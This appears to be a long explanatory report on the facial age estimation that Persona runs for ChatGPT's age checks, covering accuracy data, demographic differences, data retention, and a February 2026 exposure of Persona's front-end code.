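*Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (Athar, Koner and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete system of this kind, developed for Aadhaar, India's national identity programme, to help staff spot people who misstate their age. A detector first finds the face and marks five points: the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then rotates, shifts and scales the picture until those points sit in standard positions. This alignment reduced the average error on the test pictures from 3.77 years to 2.94.

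A neural network then estimates the person's age from the aligned picture. The researchers trained theirs on 1.45 million faces with recorded birth dates. In each round of training, the network estimated the ages of 512 faces, and the training procedure adjusted it slightly to reduce the errors. After 80,000 rounds, it could estimate the age of a face it had never processed before. Age estimation needs only one picture, whereas face recognition compares two to check whether they show the same person, but the law may still treat that one picture as biometric data.

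The last step compares the estimate with a pass mark, which is either the legal age or the legal age plus a buffer. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a pass mark of 25 has become standard for a legal limit of 18, a policy known as Challenge 25. This seven-year buffer is more than twice what Persona recommends. A developer could instead train a network to judge directly whether someone is over 18, but when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested both approaches, the direct one was no more accurate.

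### Whose model does Persona use?

Persona calls its age estimator "proprietary". It also says it collected the training pictures with an unnamed "technology partner", and that the two companies work together to improve the model. The partner is almost certainly Paravision, a face-analysis company in San Francisco. Paravision's *White Paper* on the Australian trial, last revised in March 2026, states that Persona uses Paravision's age estimation model in its identity workflow, under a partnership that began in 2023.

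The two accounts are compatible if "proprietary" refers to the whole product. Persona describes the selfie capture, quality checks and surrounding process as its own work, but doesn't say the same of the core model. Persona says development used more than one million images. Paravision's introductory *White Paper* gives a figure of over 800,000, including more than 600,000 for training, so the companies may be describing different versions. Neither company says which version is used for ChatGPT users, and Persona could have changed the model since March.

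### What the average error leaves out

Companies usually report accuracy as the *mean absolute error* (MAE), the average gap between estimated and true age, ignoring direction:

MAE = (|estimate₁ − age₁| + … + |estimateₙ − ageₙ|) / *n*.

If the software estimates three 19-year-olds at 17, 20 and 24, its errors are 2, 1 and 5 years, and the mean absolute error (MAE) is about 2.7 years. With a pass mark of 18, only the person estimated at 17 fails, even though the estimate of 24 is further off. The MAE alone is not enough to calculate how many people pass, because that also depends on how the errors are spread.

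As a simplification, suppose that errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero, and that the MAE is 2.5 years at every age. The standard deviation of a normal distribution is √(π/2), or about 1.25, times its MAE, so here it is about 3.1 years. The chance that someone of age *a* passes a mark of *T* is then Φ((*a* − *T*)/3.1), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For people on their birthdays, this gives:

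| True age | Pass mark 18 | Pass mark 21 | Pass mark 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 17 | 37% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 19 | 63% | 26% | 3% |
| 22 | 90% | 63% | 17% |
| 25 | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 94% |

Raising the minimum estimated age from 18 to 21 keeps out most of the 16-year-olds who would otherwise pass, but it also rejects nearly three-quarters of 19-year-olds. A 19-year-old has the same chance of passing when the minimum is 21 as a 16-year-old has when it is 18, because both are two years below the minimum.

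OpenAI hasn't published its pass mark or buffer, so in this example the 22-year-old Canadian student's chance of passing could be anywhere between 17 and 90 per cent, and she can't tell in advance whether the selfie is worth trying.

### Persona's results in Australia

The Australian government supported a large trial of age checks in 2025, called the Age Assurance Technology Trial. Its *Age Estimation Test Report* (2025) covers Persona separately. Between April and June, evaluators sent 2,222 pictures to Persona's software and compared its estimates with the true ages. More than 1,100 of the pictures were selfie portraits of people aged 14 to 23, and others came from schools that took part. The evaluators set the minimum age at 13, 16 and 18 in turn, with no buffer, to measure the estimates themselves.

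| True age | Pictures | Passed at 18 | MAE (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 72 | 10% | 1.68 |
| 16 | 135 | 34% | 1.38 |
| 17 | 167 | 53% | 1.53 |
| 18 | 360 | 74% | 1.41 |
| 19 | 353 | 63% | 1.41 |
| 20 | 204 | 75% | 1.65 |
| 21 | 48 | 96% | 2.04 |
| 22 | 40 | 98% | 2.20 |
| 23 | 24 | 96% | 2.48 |
| 25 and over | 121 | 100% | not given |

The software accepted more than half of the 17-year-olds and refused more than a third of the 19-year-olds. It refused almost nobody above 20, even though its mean absolute error was higher for them, because an error of two years doesn't make a 22-year-old appear under 18. The evaluators compared the results near the pass mark with human judgement, which they estimated to be correct 60 to 70 per cent of the time. They concluded that reliable use requires a buffer of at least two to three years.

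They also tested 536 pupils aged 11 to 17 in schools. After a briefing, the pupils went through Persona's check on their own. Of the 22 pupils aged 17, 13 passed as adults. This is better evidence about real conditions than tests that send pictures straight to the software, but the numbers are small, and the test included no adults, so it did not measure how often Persona wrongly refuses them.

Paravision calculates that Persona's mean absolute error (MAE) averaged 1.56 years across the trial, the lowest of any participant. The next lowest was 1.66. Persona's figure matches an unweighted average of all the age groups in the laboratory and school tests, so two children under ten count as much as 360 eighteen-year-olds. When Paravision compares how often each vendor's software wrongly accepts or refuses people, it leaves out everyone within two years of the pass mark. This may be fair between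 vendors, but it excludes the adults who have the most trouble passing.

Persona attributes one weak result, a mean absolute error (MAE) of 2.5 years for 15-year-olds, to a single Indigenous participant whose age the software estimated at 62. The published figures don't fit that explanation. For the 22 fifteen-year-olds tested in schools, the trial's published MAE was 2.38 years with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, but one error of 47 years among 22 people would raise the standard deviation to nearly 10. Perhaps the evaluators left the case out of that calculation. If the software did make such an error, no practical buffer would have stopped that 15-year-old from passing.

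### Why estimates drift towards the middle

Many estimators overestimate young people's ages and underestimate old people's, partly because of how developers train them. Suppose the training pictures include equal numbers of people aged 16, 20 and 24 who all look the same age. If the training formula penalises the square of the error, as it does early in Athar and colleagues' training, the best single estimate for all of them is the average, 20. That is four years too high for the 16-year-olds and four years too low for the 24-year-olds.

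Across a whole population, the average estimate for people of age *a* behaves roughly like

*m* + *k*(*a* − *m*),

where *m* is the typical age in the training data and *k* is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as faces become harder to tell apart. With *m* = 30 and *k* = 0.9, the average estimate is 19.2 for 18-year-olds and 57 for 60-year-olds. A model like this makes it slightly easier for an 18-year-old to pass, and for a 17-year-old too.

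The direction of the drift near 18 therefore depends on the training pictures. A developer who adds many teenagers and young adults, as would be sensible for an age-check product, moves the middle of the training ages down. The Australian results are weak evidence of this. If errors were symmetrical, about 40 per cent of the 17-year-olds should have passed, even if their average age was 17 and a half, but 53 per cent did. At most 17 per cent of the 20-year-olds should have failed, but 25 per cent did. The estimates seem to be pulled towards 18 or 19 from both sides, which would increase both kinds of error at a pass mark of 18. This is an inference from a few hundred pictures, and neither company publishes the ages in its training data.

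### Certification

Persona lists a Level 3 certificate from the Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS), a British body that tests age-check products, but the product description it gave the Australian trial listed Level 2. Persona may have moved up since, or it may be relying on the certificate of its supplier, Paravision, which holds Level 3. Biometric Update's *Paravision age estimation aces Challenge 25 test in ACCS evaluation* reports that Paravision was one of only six companies to reach that level.

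In the Challenge 25 part of the test, Paravision's software did not wrongly estimate anyone to be over 25. It also scored perfectly for every demographic group in a separate bias evaluation, according to Paravision (2025). These are good results for keeping minors out, but they hardly measure its accuracy for adults, since software that estimated everyone's age at 12 would score just as well. By Persona's figures, only about 2 per cent of 18- to 20-year-olds get an estimate of 25 or more, so under Challenge 25 the other 98 per cent would have to show ID.

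Persona also reports error figures from a British conformity assessment with about 2,000 samples. The mean absolute error was 1.41 years for under-18s and 1.76 years for people aged 18 to 20, close to the Australian results. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, though the Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS) was involved in both the British assessment and the running of the Australian trial.

### NIST's tests

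NIST runs the largest public comparison of age estimators. Developers submit their software, and NIST tests it on about eleven million government photographs: visa photos, police mugshots, border-crossing photos and immigration-office portraits. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results for six algorithms. The August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms from 20 developers, but none from Persona or Paravision.

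Neither company is among the new entrants that the trade publication Biometric Update named in early 2026. Those were Yoti and Privately in January, ROC and Shufti in February, and Dermalog, Innovatrics, Cognitec and Onfido in May. NIST updated its results again on 29 July, according to Rijo, so either company could have been added since. Persona lists NIST among the bodies that have evaluated its age estimation and "broader age assurance solutions", but doesn't say which test it means. It may mean NIST's testing of face recognition, which Persona uses to match a selfie to an ID.

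NIST's figures therefore describe Persona's competitors. On one set of visa photographs, the best MAE fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024. When NIST announced the 2024 results, Hanaoka said there was still "room for improvement across the board". In the August 2025 edition, the MAE for people aged 18 to 24 in the immigration-office portraits ranged from 2.2 years for Regula's algorithm, the best, to 5.9 for the worst. Persona reports 2.30 years for the same ages on a benchmark of about 200,000 samples from a partner. That would put it near the top, but the tests used different pictures, so the ranking is only a guess.

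Picture quality strongly affects the results. Algorithms generally did worse on border pictures, which officers take quickly with a webcam, than on office portraits of the same people. Robin Tombs, the chief executive of Yoti, argues that NIST's mugshots come closest to phone selfies. On the sharper mugshots, Yoti's algorithm had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 1.71 years for white men aged 18 to 30 (Biometric Update, *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms fresh focus on interocular distance*). Yoti is a vendor and chose a favourable case, but the point about picture quality is sound. Algorithm rankings also shift with the ages counted, the demographic group and the pass mark (Singal, 2026, *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*).

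In NIST's tests, Regula's algorithm accepted fewer minors but refused more adults as the buffer grew. With a pass mark of 22, it accepted 2.1 per cent of minors and refused 6.9 per cent of adults. At 25 it accepted 0.3 per cent of minors and refused 12.6 per cent of adults, and at 31 it accepted 0.1 per cent and refused 25.5 per cent. The rates for minors give more weight to older teenagers, who are more likely to try to get past a check.

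Almost all the adults whom Regula's algorithm refused were young. At a pass mark of 25, it accepted just 4 per cent of 18-year-olds and 12 per cent of 20-year-olds. Its overall refusal rate was only 12.6 per cent because NIST counts every age from 18 to 71 equally, and the seven years from 18 to 24 make up 13 per cent of that range. An algorithm that refused everyone under 25 and nobody else would therefore have a refusal rate of 13 per cent.

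### Sex, region of birth and skin tone

Most algorithms in NIST's tests make larger errors for women than for men, and they more often accept underage girls as adults. In the August 2025 edition, Yoti's newest algorithm estimated that 5.6 per cent of girls aged 14 to 17 were 25 or over, compared with 0.8 per cent of boys. Daon's algorithm erred more often for boys. If software tends to overestimate young women's ages, it should also refuse fewer adult women. That fits one result from May 2026, reported in Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, in which Onfido's algorithm wrongly refused 6.0 per cent of women and 12.8 per cent of men.

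The differences by region of birth are larger still. With a pass mark of 25, an algorithm from Neurotechnology accepted 84 per cent of 17-year-old men born in West Africa and 6 per cent of those born in Eastern Europe. Better algorithms have smaller gaps. A recent one from Innovatrics accepted 17 per cent of 17-year-old women born in East Africa and about 1 per cent of those born in East Asia. For most algorithms, 17-year-old men born in Eastern Europe were the least likely to pass as 25. This protects minors in that group, but more of its young adults probably fail too.

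NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity because it considers skin tone measured from a photograph unreliable. It compares six regions, as it lists them, in Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe, and includes no country in the Americas or Western Europe.

When the Australian evaluators tested Persona, they used a software classifier to sort the pictures by skin tone. The mean absolute error was 1.39 years for the lightest group, 1.52 for the middle group and 1.95 for the darkest. At a pass mark of 18, Persona wrongly refused 28 per cent of adults in the lightest group and 10 per cent in the darkest. It wrongly accepted 14 per cent of minors in the lightest group and 23 per cent in the darkest. So the larger errors for darker-skinned people seem to be mostly overestimates, which help adults pass but leave minors less protected.

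The percentages for the darkest group represent 10 of 101 adults and 24 of 105 minors, so a few different pictures could change them noticeably. The evaluators also did not give the ages within each group. If the darker-skinned adults in the sample were older on average, fewer of them would have failed for that reason alone. In a separate manual test, Persona's estimate was three to four years off for a Torres Strait Islander user at the 13-year mark. This was the only failure among the 19 situations tested.

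Persona's own benchmark groups people by self-reported race. Among those aged 18 to 24, the mean absolute error ranged from 1.90 years for Black women to 2.86 for South Asian men. Persona describes the variation as relatively small. These figures don't show whether the estimates were too high or too low, so they can't show which group's adults Persona refuses most often.

### Does a second selfie help?

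The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself every day since 2000, in nearly the same pose each time. NIST bought almost 2,000 of the pictures and ran the algorithms on them. The estimates for consecutive days differed by one to three years on average, depending on the algorithm. The first six algorithms also overestimated his age by around five years, often throughout the period, and NIST doesn't know why.

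Both findings matter to an adult who has just failed. The daily variation means that another picture may give a different result. In a video of one of the NIST researchers, the estimates shifted as he talked, smiled and frowned, and they tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses. (Glasses are no way round Persona's check, or at least weren't in Australia, where the software stopped people from using age estimation while wearing them.)

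In the worked example, a 19-year-old has a 26 per cent chance of passing a mark of 21. Three independent attempts would raise the chance of passing at least once to about 60 per cent. But they would also raise a 16-year-old's chance from 6 to about 16 per cent, which is a good reason for OpenAI to limit attempts.

If software consistently estimates Kalina's age five years too high, it may consistently estimate someone else's five years too low, and that person is likely to fail again after failing once. A 22-year-old whose estimates centre on 17 will usually fail a threshold of 21, even in good light. Nothing in the picture distinguishes her from a 17-year-old who looks 17, so a developer can't correct the error for her without also letting that 17-year-old in. Better software can reduce the random variation between pictures, but it can't remove the differences in how fast people's faces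 age.

### Does an ID repair a wrong refusal?

Vendors reply that someone whose selfie is refused only has to pass a stronger check. Persona compares its method to shops and bars, where staff ask for ID only when a customer looks young. The Australian evaluators reasoned similarly. They found that many people aged 18 to 20 would have to go on to age verification, and they judged the performance good for commercial use in retail. On this view, the student whose selfie fails loses a minute or two and then scans her passport.

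The reply is convincing for adults who have an accepted ID and don't mind sending it. It also explains why a vendor can recommend a large buffer, since each wrong refusal does little harm. But it holds only if the customer has turned on the ID step, which OpenAI has not confirmed for ChatGPT. Without that step, the comparison with a bar fails, because a bar always lets people show ID.

Showing an ID after failing the selfie check isn't an option for adults who have no accepted document. Imagine 1,000 people aged 19, a pass mark of 21 and the same errors as in the worked example, so that about 740 fail the selfie check. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of those 740 has no accepted ID. Then 666 could use an ID and 74 couldn't. The true number could be higher, since people who have just turned 18 have had less time to get a driving licence or passport. Most older adults without ID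 will pass the selfie check, so they won't need one.

Persona told the Australian trial that it supports several methods for people without ID, but OpenAI's instructions for ChatGPT mention only one, the selfie.

The 666 who can use an ID end up handing over both a selfie and a document, so most 19-year-olds in this example lose the selfie's privacy benefit, which is not having to hand over a document. Nearly everyone aged 30 sends only the selfie. Lowering the pass mark to 18 would halve the number of 19-year-olds with no way to pass, from 74 to about 37, but it would also raise the share of 16-year-olds who pass from 6 to 26 per cent.

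## Who keeps the selfie, the ID and the birth date, and for how long?

Persona receives the selfie and the ID, and OpenAI says Persona deletes them within seven days of the check. OpenAI receives a birth date or an estimated age, and it hasn't set a deadline for deleting it. Both companies are less clear about other data from the check, such as the text Persona reads from an ID and the details it collects about the user's phone.

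OpenAI decides what happens to the data, which Persona handles on its behalf. Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026), last updated on 9 April, so mostly describes defaults that a customer can change, and it refers readers to the customer's privacy notice for specifics. When the security company Malwarebytes wrote about Persona's data collection, Persona replied in March 2026 that its customers control how it handles and deletes data (Malwarebytes, *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*, 2026). OpenAI therefore controls the seven-day limit for ChatGPT.

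### The selfie

A selfie check produces a picture and the measurements that Persona's software extracts from it, which Persona calls facial geometry. If the software only estimates an age, Persona says the measurements don't uniquely identify the person and that it deletes them as soon as it has a result.

If Persona also compares the selfie with the portrait on an ID, it extracts measurements from both pictures, and these can identify someone. By default it deletes these measurements immediately too. A customer may tell Persona to keep them longer to detect or investigate fraud, but only if the user is told when giving consent. The consent screen should show any longer period that applies, so it is worth taking a screenshot of it.

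OpenAI's seven-day limit covers the pictures, but it starts "after verification", so it is unclear how it applies to failed and abandoned attempts. Suppose the 22-year-old Canadian student fails twice with a selfie, gives up halfway through a third attempt, and passes the next day with her passport. By default, Persona deletes data once there is an outcome. A refusal presumably counts as an outcome, but an abandoned attempt may never have one. Neither company explains what happens to the selfie from the third attempt.

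### The ID and the text on it

OpenAI's retention limit applies to "your uploaded ID or selfie". Persona's software also extracts details from the ID as separate text. By default, Persona would delete this text immediately, but OpenAI could ask it to keep the text longer for fraud prevention, and OpenAI's help page doesn't rule this out.

OpenAI lets adults cover the ID numbers before photographing an ID, which leaves less data to delete. This may not fully work on a North American driver's licence, because the barcode on the back usually encodes the licence number and address, and Persona lists barcodes among the data it may collect. In most countries, a passport's photo page shows no home address, but the passport number also appears in the machine-readable lines at the bottom.

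### Data about the phone and its owner

During an age check, Persona may also collect the IP address, device type, operating system, browser, cookies and device identifiers. It infers the user's city from the IP address, and it records how long the check takes and whether the user copies and pastes text. Some of this helps catch fraud. For example, a phone that verifies thirty accounts in an afternoon would look suspicious even if every selfie passed.

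Under the policy, Persona may compare a person's details with records from credit bureaus, utility companies and government registries. The user also authorises their mobile carrier to disclose information about their account and phone for as long as they remain a customer of the company that ordered the check, which could be many years for a ChatGPT user. Persona limits the purpose of these disclosures to assessing age, evaluating the device and preventing fraud.

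These permissions cover a range of possible checks, and Persona says it doesn't need every item each time. OpenAI mentions only the selfie and the ID. It doesn't say whether its check uses carrier data or outside records, or how long Persona keeps device data. Malwarebytes reported that Persona can retain IP addresses, device fingerprints, ID numbers, phone numbers, names and faces for up to three years. That describes what the platform permits across all its customers, so it is poor evidence of what Persona keeps after a ChatGPT age check, or for how long.

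### What OpenAI learns

OpenAI says on a help page that it "does not see what you share with Persona". That claim is too broad, because OpenAI also says there that it receives a date of birth or an age prediction, and someone who uploads a passport has shared the date of birth printed on it. The page's narrower claim, that OpenAI doesn't receive the ID or the selfie, is consistent with the rest of the page.

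OpenAI needs to know only that a user is 18 or over to lift the teenage restrictions. It can use a 16-year-old's full birth date to move the account to the adult version on the right day, but it has no such use for a 40-year-old's. OpenAI may want an adult's birth date to correct the date on the account or to keep evidence of the check, but it hasn't given a reason.

An adult who passes with only a selfie probably reveals less than one who also shows an ID. OpenAI then receives an age estimate, but it doesn't say whether this is a number such as 24, a range or simply "over 18". A birth date is also more useful to a thief than an age estimate, since some banks and phone companies still ask callers for their birth date to confirm their identity.

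Persona's *Controller Privacy Policy* (2026) describes a service called Relay that gives a business only the result of the claim it wanted checked, such as pass or fail, and says Persona deletes the supporting data afterwards. For the ChatGPT check, however, OpenAI says it receives at least some age information along with the result.

Persona can also give its customers much more. Persona's *Your identity matters. So does your privacy* says that the company requesting a check "can access the information you submit", and names Relay as an example of a more limited arrangement. In a 2025 post on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, a developer also noted that a Persona customer's software can retrieve details of a government ID check. The developer was objecting to the identity verification that OpenAI requires for some users of its programming tools, not to the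 age check.

OpenAI's statement and Persona's can both be true. Persona may have switched off OpenAI's access to the pictures for age checks, or OpenAI may have access and not use it. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which. Switching off access would protect users better, because a policy against looking at pictures is easier to change than a system that doesn't supply them. Any access should end when Persona deletes the pictures.

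### How long OpenAI keeps the age

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August, counts information that users give "a vendor operating on our behalf" to establish their age as data OpenAI collects. Its *US privacy policy* (2026), dated 18 May, has the same clause. Both say that OpenAI keeps personal data for as long as it needs it to provide its services or for other legitimate business purposes, but neither gives a specific period for age data. OpenAI's *Korea Consent Form Information* makes agreeing to this collection a condition of full registration and also gives no period for age data.

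OpenAI probably keeps the result of the check for as long as the account exists, because it has to know which accounts are verified to exempt them from age prediction. That requires a mark on the account, but not a birth date. When a user deletes the account, OpenAI removes the personal data within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, security and fraud.

OpenAI says that it uses the birth date or estimate only as its privacy policy describes, but the policy allows many uses. In Europe, it lists the category that includes information from age checks among the data used for personalising the service and for research and development. Birth dates that users supply when they open an account belong to another category, which OpenAI may use to personalise ads for users of the free and Go plans who consent. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a birth date from Persona joins that second category.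 Using it for ads would be surprising, but the policy doesn't clearly rule that out.

### "Immediately", seven days, one year or three?

The published retention periods range from zero to three years, partly because they describe different checks. The one-year and three-year figures became prominent in February 2026, when a security researcher known as Celeste questioned Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, by email. Celeste published his answers in *the watchers, pt. 2* (2026).

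| Date | Statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | PiunikaWeb, reporting OpenAI's promise: deletion immediately after verification | ChatGPT age check |
| February 2026 | Song, quoted by Celeste: Persona schedules redaction immediately after completion | Age verification |
| February 2026 | Song, quoted by Celeste: OpenAI's policy is one year | Apparently identity verification |
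| February 2026 | Song, quoted by Celeste: Persona's maximum is three years | All of Persona's customers |
| April 2026 | Persona: immediate deletion by default, longer if the customer asks | Age checks |
| April 2026 | Persona: deletion on completion or within three years of the last interaction | Face measurements from identity verification |
| November 2026 | OpenAI: deletion of the ID or selfie within seven days | ChatGPT age check |

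Song gave the one-year figure when asked how long Persona keeps biometric data, then discussed "sensitive use cases like age verification" separately. This suggests that OpenAI's year applies to identity verification, although he didn't say so outright. Craig reported for DL News that the researchers had attributed the phrase "up to a year" to OpenAI and asked how it fitted with the three years in Persona's code. The figure isn't in OpenAI's current privacy policies or in *API Organization Verification*, its guide to the identity check, which states that it does not cover age verification.

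Persona could keep the data for more than three years after an OpenAI check, because for identity checks it counts from a person's "last interaction with Persona", and many companies use Persona. If someone verified their identity for OpenAI in 2026 and for another company in 2028, the limit might move from 2029 to 2031. But Persona may mean only interactions on behalf of the same customer, and a customer's shorter period would apply first. The clause covers only the measurements of the face and sets no limit for the picture of the ID, which is why the developer on OpenAI's forum presumed in 2025 that Persona kept IDs indefinitely. Song didn't restrict his three-year maximum to face data, which suggests that it applies to IDs too.

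For the age check itself, the sources conflict on whether deletion happens "immediately" or "within seven days". Both may describe the same process. Song wrote that Persona schedules the deletion on completion, and a scheduled deletion may take some days to reach every copy. OpenAI may instead have chosen a week so that Persona could investigate suspicious attempts. PiunikaWeb paraphrased the promise of immediate deletion without quoting it, so it is unclear how firm OpenAI's original wording was. An adult deciding whether to upload a passport should assume a week, because that is the most recent statement and comes from the company that sets the period.

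Short retention makes fraud harder to detect, because Persona's optional Repeat check can't recognise a reused ID once Persona has erased its details. If Persona deletes everything within a week, an 18-year-old could lend a driver's licence to a different friend every fortnight without being detected by the check. OpenAI would have to accept that risk or let Persona keep some trace of each ID. For identity verification, OpenAI allows each person to verify only one account or organisation. Enforcing that limit over time requires some lasting record, which may explain why the identity check has a longer retention period.

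The seven-day limit doesn't apply to everyone who has to prove their age to OpenAI. Italians whose accounts OpenAI has deactivated may go through Stripe instead. OpenAI says on that page that it doesn't receive the ID or selfie in "Persona verification", but it doesn't say the same about Stripe. An Italian adult who recovers an account through Stripe and then wants the teenage restrictions lifted has to give their data to both companies.

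### Persona's subcontractors

Persona runs part of the check on other companies' machines. As of late November 2026, it listed 17 outside companies that may process personal data for its customers, besides three of its own subsidiaries. It marked ten of the 17 as required. Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud provide the infrastructure, and Amazon also processes images. MongoDB, Snowflake and ClickHouse supply databases, and Cloudflare handles network traffic and security. The other four, Elasticsearch, Sigma Computing, IBM and DBT, search, analyse or move data.

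Persona's privacy policy names only Amazon, Google Cloud and MongoDB for biometric data in age checks, so a required subcontractor doesn't necessarily receive selfies. But the longer list of required subcontractors makes deletion harder, since any system that holds a copy of someone's record has to erase it too.

Paravision, whose software Persona uses to estimate ages, is not on the list, most likely because Persona runs the software itself and doesn't send Paravision any pictures. Persona also says it doesn't use personal data from these checks to train AI models, so a ChatGPT user's selfie shouldn't be used to train Paravision's models.

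Persona uses the other seven outside companies only for some services. They include FingerprintJS, which analyses devices, and Resistant AI, which analyses documents. Three more, Anthropic, Groqcloud and OpenAI, do "Data Extraction and Analysis", so OpenAI is both a customer of Persona and a possible subcontractor. If Persona used an OpenAI model to read the IDs of ChatGPT users, the pictures or their text would pass through OpenAI's systems, which would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's assurance that it doesn't receive the ID. Neither company has published anything indicating that this happens in the age check, and Persona has its own software for reading documents. It would still be useful for OpenAI to rule this out publicly.

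Nearly all the outside companies work in the United States. Google Cloud also operates in Germany for Persona, and Persona's customers can choose to store data in the US or the EU. OpenAI hasn't said which it chose, so a user in Milan can't tell from the published documents whether her ID leaves Europe.

### Being predicted or being verified

People who object to OpenAI guessing their age from their habits can stop it by verifying their age, if their account has the option, but they have to give Persona a selfie or an ID. OpenAI then has better information about their age than before, because it replaces its own guess with an estimate from the selfie or the birth date on the ID.

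Verification stops the age prediction, but OpenAI still stores the user's chats and records when and how they use ChatGPT, because it needs or wants those data for other purposes. A person who dislikes having OpenAI analyse their conversations gains little by verifying. An adult who keeps worrying that a new prediction will classify them as a teenager again gains more, and may find one selfie and a week's wait a reasonable exchange. The setting "Improve the model for everyone" controls whether OpenAI trains its models on the user's data. OpenAI doesn't say that it affects age prediction, so turning it off is not a substitute for verifying.

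Anyone can email OpenAI's privacy team to object without going through Persona. People in Europe have a stronger position because OpenAI's policy there recognises a right to object to processing based on the company's "legitimate interests". OpenAI says it relies on those interests to estimate ages where no specific law requires it to. Where a law does, OpenAI relies on that legal obligation instead, and the right to object described in the policy doesn't apply. The US policy doesn't list a right to object.

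OpenAI doesn't explain what happens to an account after a successful objection to age prediction. It might leave the user in the adult version based on their stated birth date. But OpenAI defaults to the teenage version when in doubt, so an adult whose objection succeeds could conceivably lose the adult version as a result. It would be sensible to ask about this in the same email.

An adult can also stay in the teenage version by refusing both the selfie and the ID check. This keeps their data away from Persona, but OpenAI keeps predicting their age.

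### Can a user check that the data are gone?

Users can ask to see or delete their data through Persona's online privacy portal. Persona either handles the request itself or passes it to the company that ordered the check. For ChatGPT that should be OpenAI, which also accepts requests directly. If the student asks for her data on the tenth day and receives a copy of her passport, she knows that the promise to delete it was broken. If she receives nothing, the companies may have deleted the picture, or their search may have missed it. Persona asks people not to attach copies of their ID to these requests, which avoids creating another copy.

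No outsider can inspect Persona's servers, its backups or the settings that OpenAI has chosen. Persona advertises a feature that automatically deletes data as soon as an age estimate is complete, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI has turned it on. Celeste listed Song's statements about retention among the claims that rested on his word alone. Celeste had read a large amount of Persona's code, but it was code for the website's visible pages, which doesn't show what a database still holds.

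Persona says it has a SOC 2 Type II report and ISO 27001 certification, two common forms of outside review for information security. These make careless handling less likely. But an auditor usually checks whether a company follows its procedures in a sample of cases, and companies normally share SOC 2 reports only with customers and others who sign a confidentiality agreement. A public audit of OpenAI's age checks, including failed attempts, backups and subcontractors' copies, would be much better evidence than either company has offered so far.

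## What did the exposure of Persona's code in February 2026 show?

On 16 February 2026, three security researchers published an analysis of 2,456 source files that Persona had left readable on a test website. The files show what Persona's software can do for all its customers combined, including banks. They contain no data about ChatGPT users and don't show which features OpenAI has turned on. The researchers also pointed out a separate server named after OpenAI. Persona says this server compares names, birth dates and countries with sanctions lists. It is the finding that matters most to ChatGPT users, including those who never take an age check.

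The researchers go by Celeste, MDL and Dziurwa. L33tz writes in *Hackers Expose Age-Verification Software Powering Surveillance Web* that the three had been looking for a way around Discord's planned age checks. Song wrote to Celeste within hours of the post, and over four days the two exchanged ten emails, which Celeste published in full. Later that week, Song complained publicly that the researchers hadn't contacted him before publishing.

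Song released part of the exchange himself, so readers can compare the two versions. His first email is stamped 7:10 p.m. on 16 February in the copy that PiunikaWeb (2026) reproduced, and 4:10 a.m. the next day in Celeste's copy. 7:10 p.m. in California is 4:10 a.m. in central Europe, so the stamps probably mark the same moment and Celeste's copy probably has the wrong time zone.

### What a source map reveals

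Programmers write a website's code in readable files with meaningful names. Before publication, a build tool removes spaces, shortens the names and merges the files, which makes the site faster and the code very hard to read. A source map reverses this by recording where each part of the compressed code came from. In an example from Persona's director of security, character 4,823 of line 1 in the compressed file comes from line 47 of a file called Form.tsx.

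Persona's source maps also included the full text of the original files. The researchers extracted it and rebuilt the project's folders, 53 megabytes in all, without decompiling anything, as they explain in excerpts that a reader named Giacomo posted online.

All of this was front-end code, which runs in a visitor's browser. Persona keeps its databases, fraud models and customers' settings on its own servers, and a source map doesn't cover them. Dataconomy (2026) therefore overstated the exposure when it wrote that Persona had exposed its "entire internal codebase".

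Persona gives every customer the same front end and uses settings to turn features on or off. Song calls the code "a superset of all features on our platform", which means it doesn't show which ones a particular customer uses. Celeste found this explanation plausible, since much business software works that way, but could not confirm that it applied to OpenAI.

In *Post-incident review*, the security director, Harris (2026), argues that the exposure revealed nothing new. Anyone who opens Persona's dashboard downloads the same code in compressed form, he writes, and Persona already documents every feature in it. That may be true, but hardly anyone reads compressed code, and the public learned how long the list of features is only from the readable files. Harris also says that Persona obscures parts of the front end to make its fraud detection harder to study, so the readable files presumably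 helped cheats a little.

Early reports said the files were on a server authorised by the US government. The address, onyx.withpersona-gov.com, belongs to a domain that Persona uses for government work. Harris says an engineer created the onyx site on 4 February to test a new server setup, kept it separate from the platform that outside assessors had examined, and left the source maps on to make debugging easier. Public records confirm the date, but the separation is Persona's claim. Celeste accepted that, if true, it would make the lapse less serious.

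### The 269 checks

L33tz reported that Persona's software performs 269 distinct checks once a user verifies their identity. These include comparing a Social Security number with death records, querying a phone carrier, examining the hidden data in a PDF and looking for a pose that the person used in an earlier selfie. Persona can also search for "adverse media" about someone in 14 categories, including terrorism and espionage.

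In *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (2026), Song tells Gioino that the 269 checks are options, and that a social network checking ages needs different ones from an employer checking a job applicant. In March, Persona told Malwarebytes that no customer uses all 269.

Persona doesn't dispute that there are 269 checks, but the files don't support the claim that everyone goes through all of them. A selfie-only age check could hardly include them all, since it involves no PDF and no Social Security number. OpenAI has confirmed only a few of the checks it uses, so the total for ChatGPT is unknown.

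### Faces compared with politicians

In their most quoted claim, the researchers told ChatGPT users that an uploaded selfie is "being compared against a database of every politician" and head of state, and their relatives. Persona does sell software that can score how closely a customer's selfie resembles a *politically exposed person*, meaning someone who holds public office or is close to someone who does. Banks have to watch for bribery among such people.

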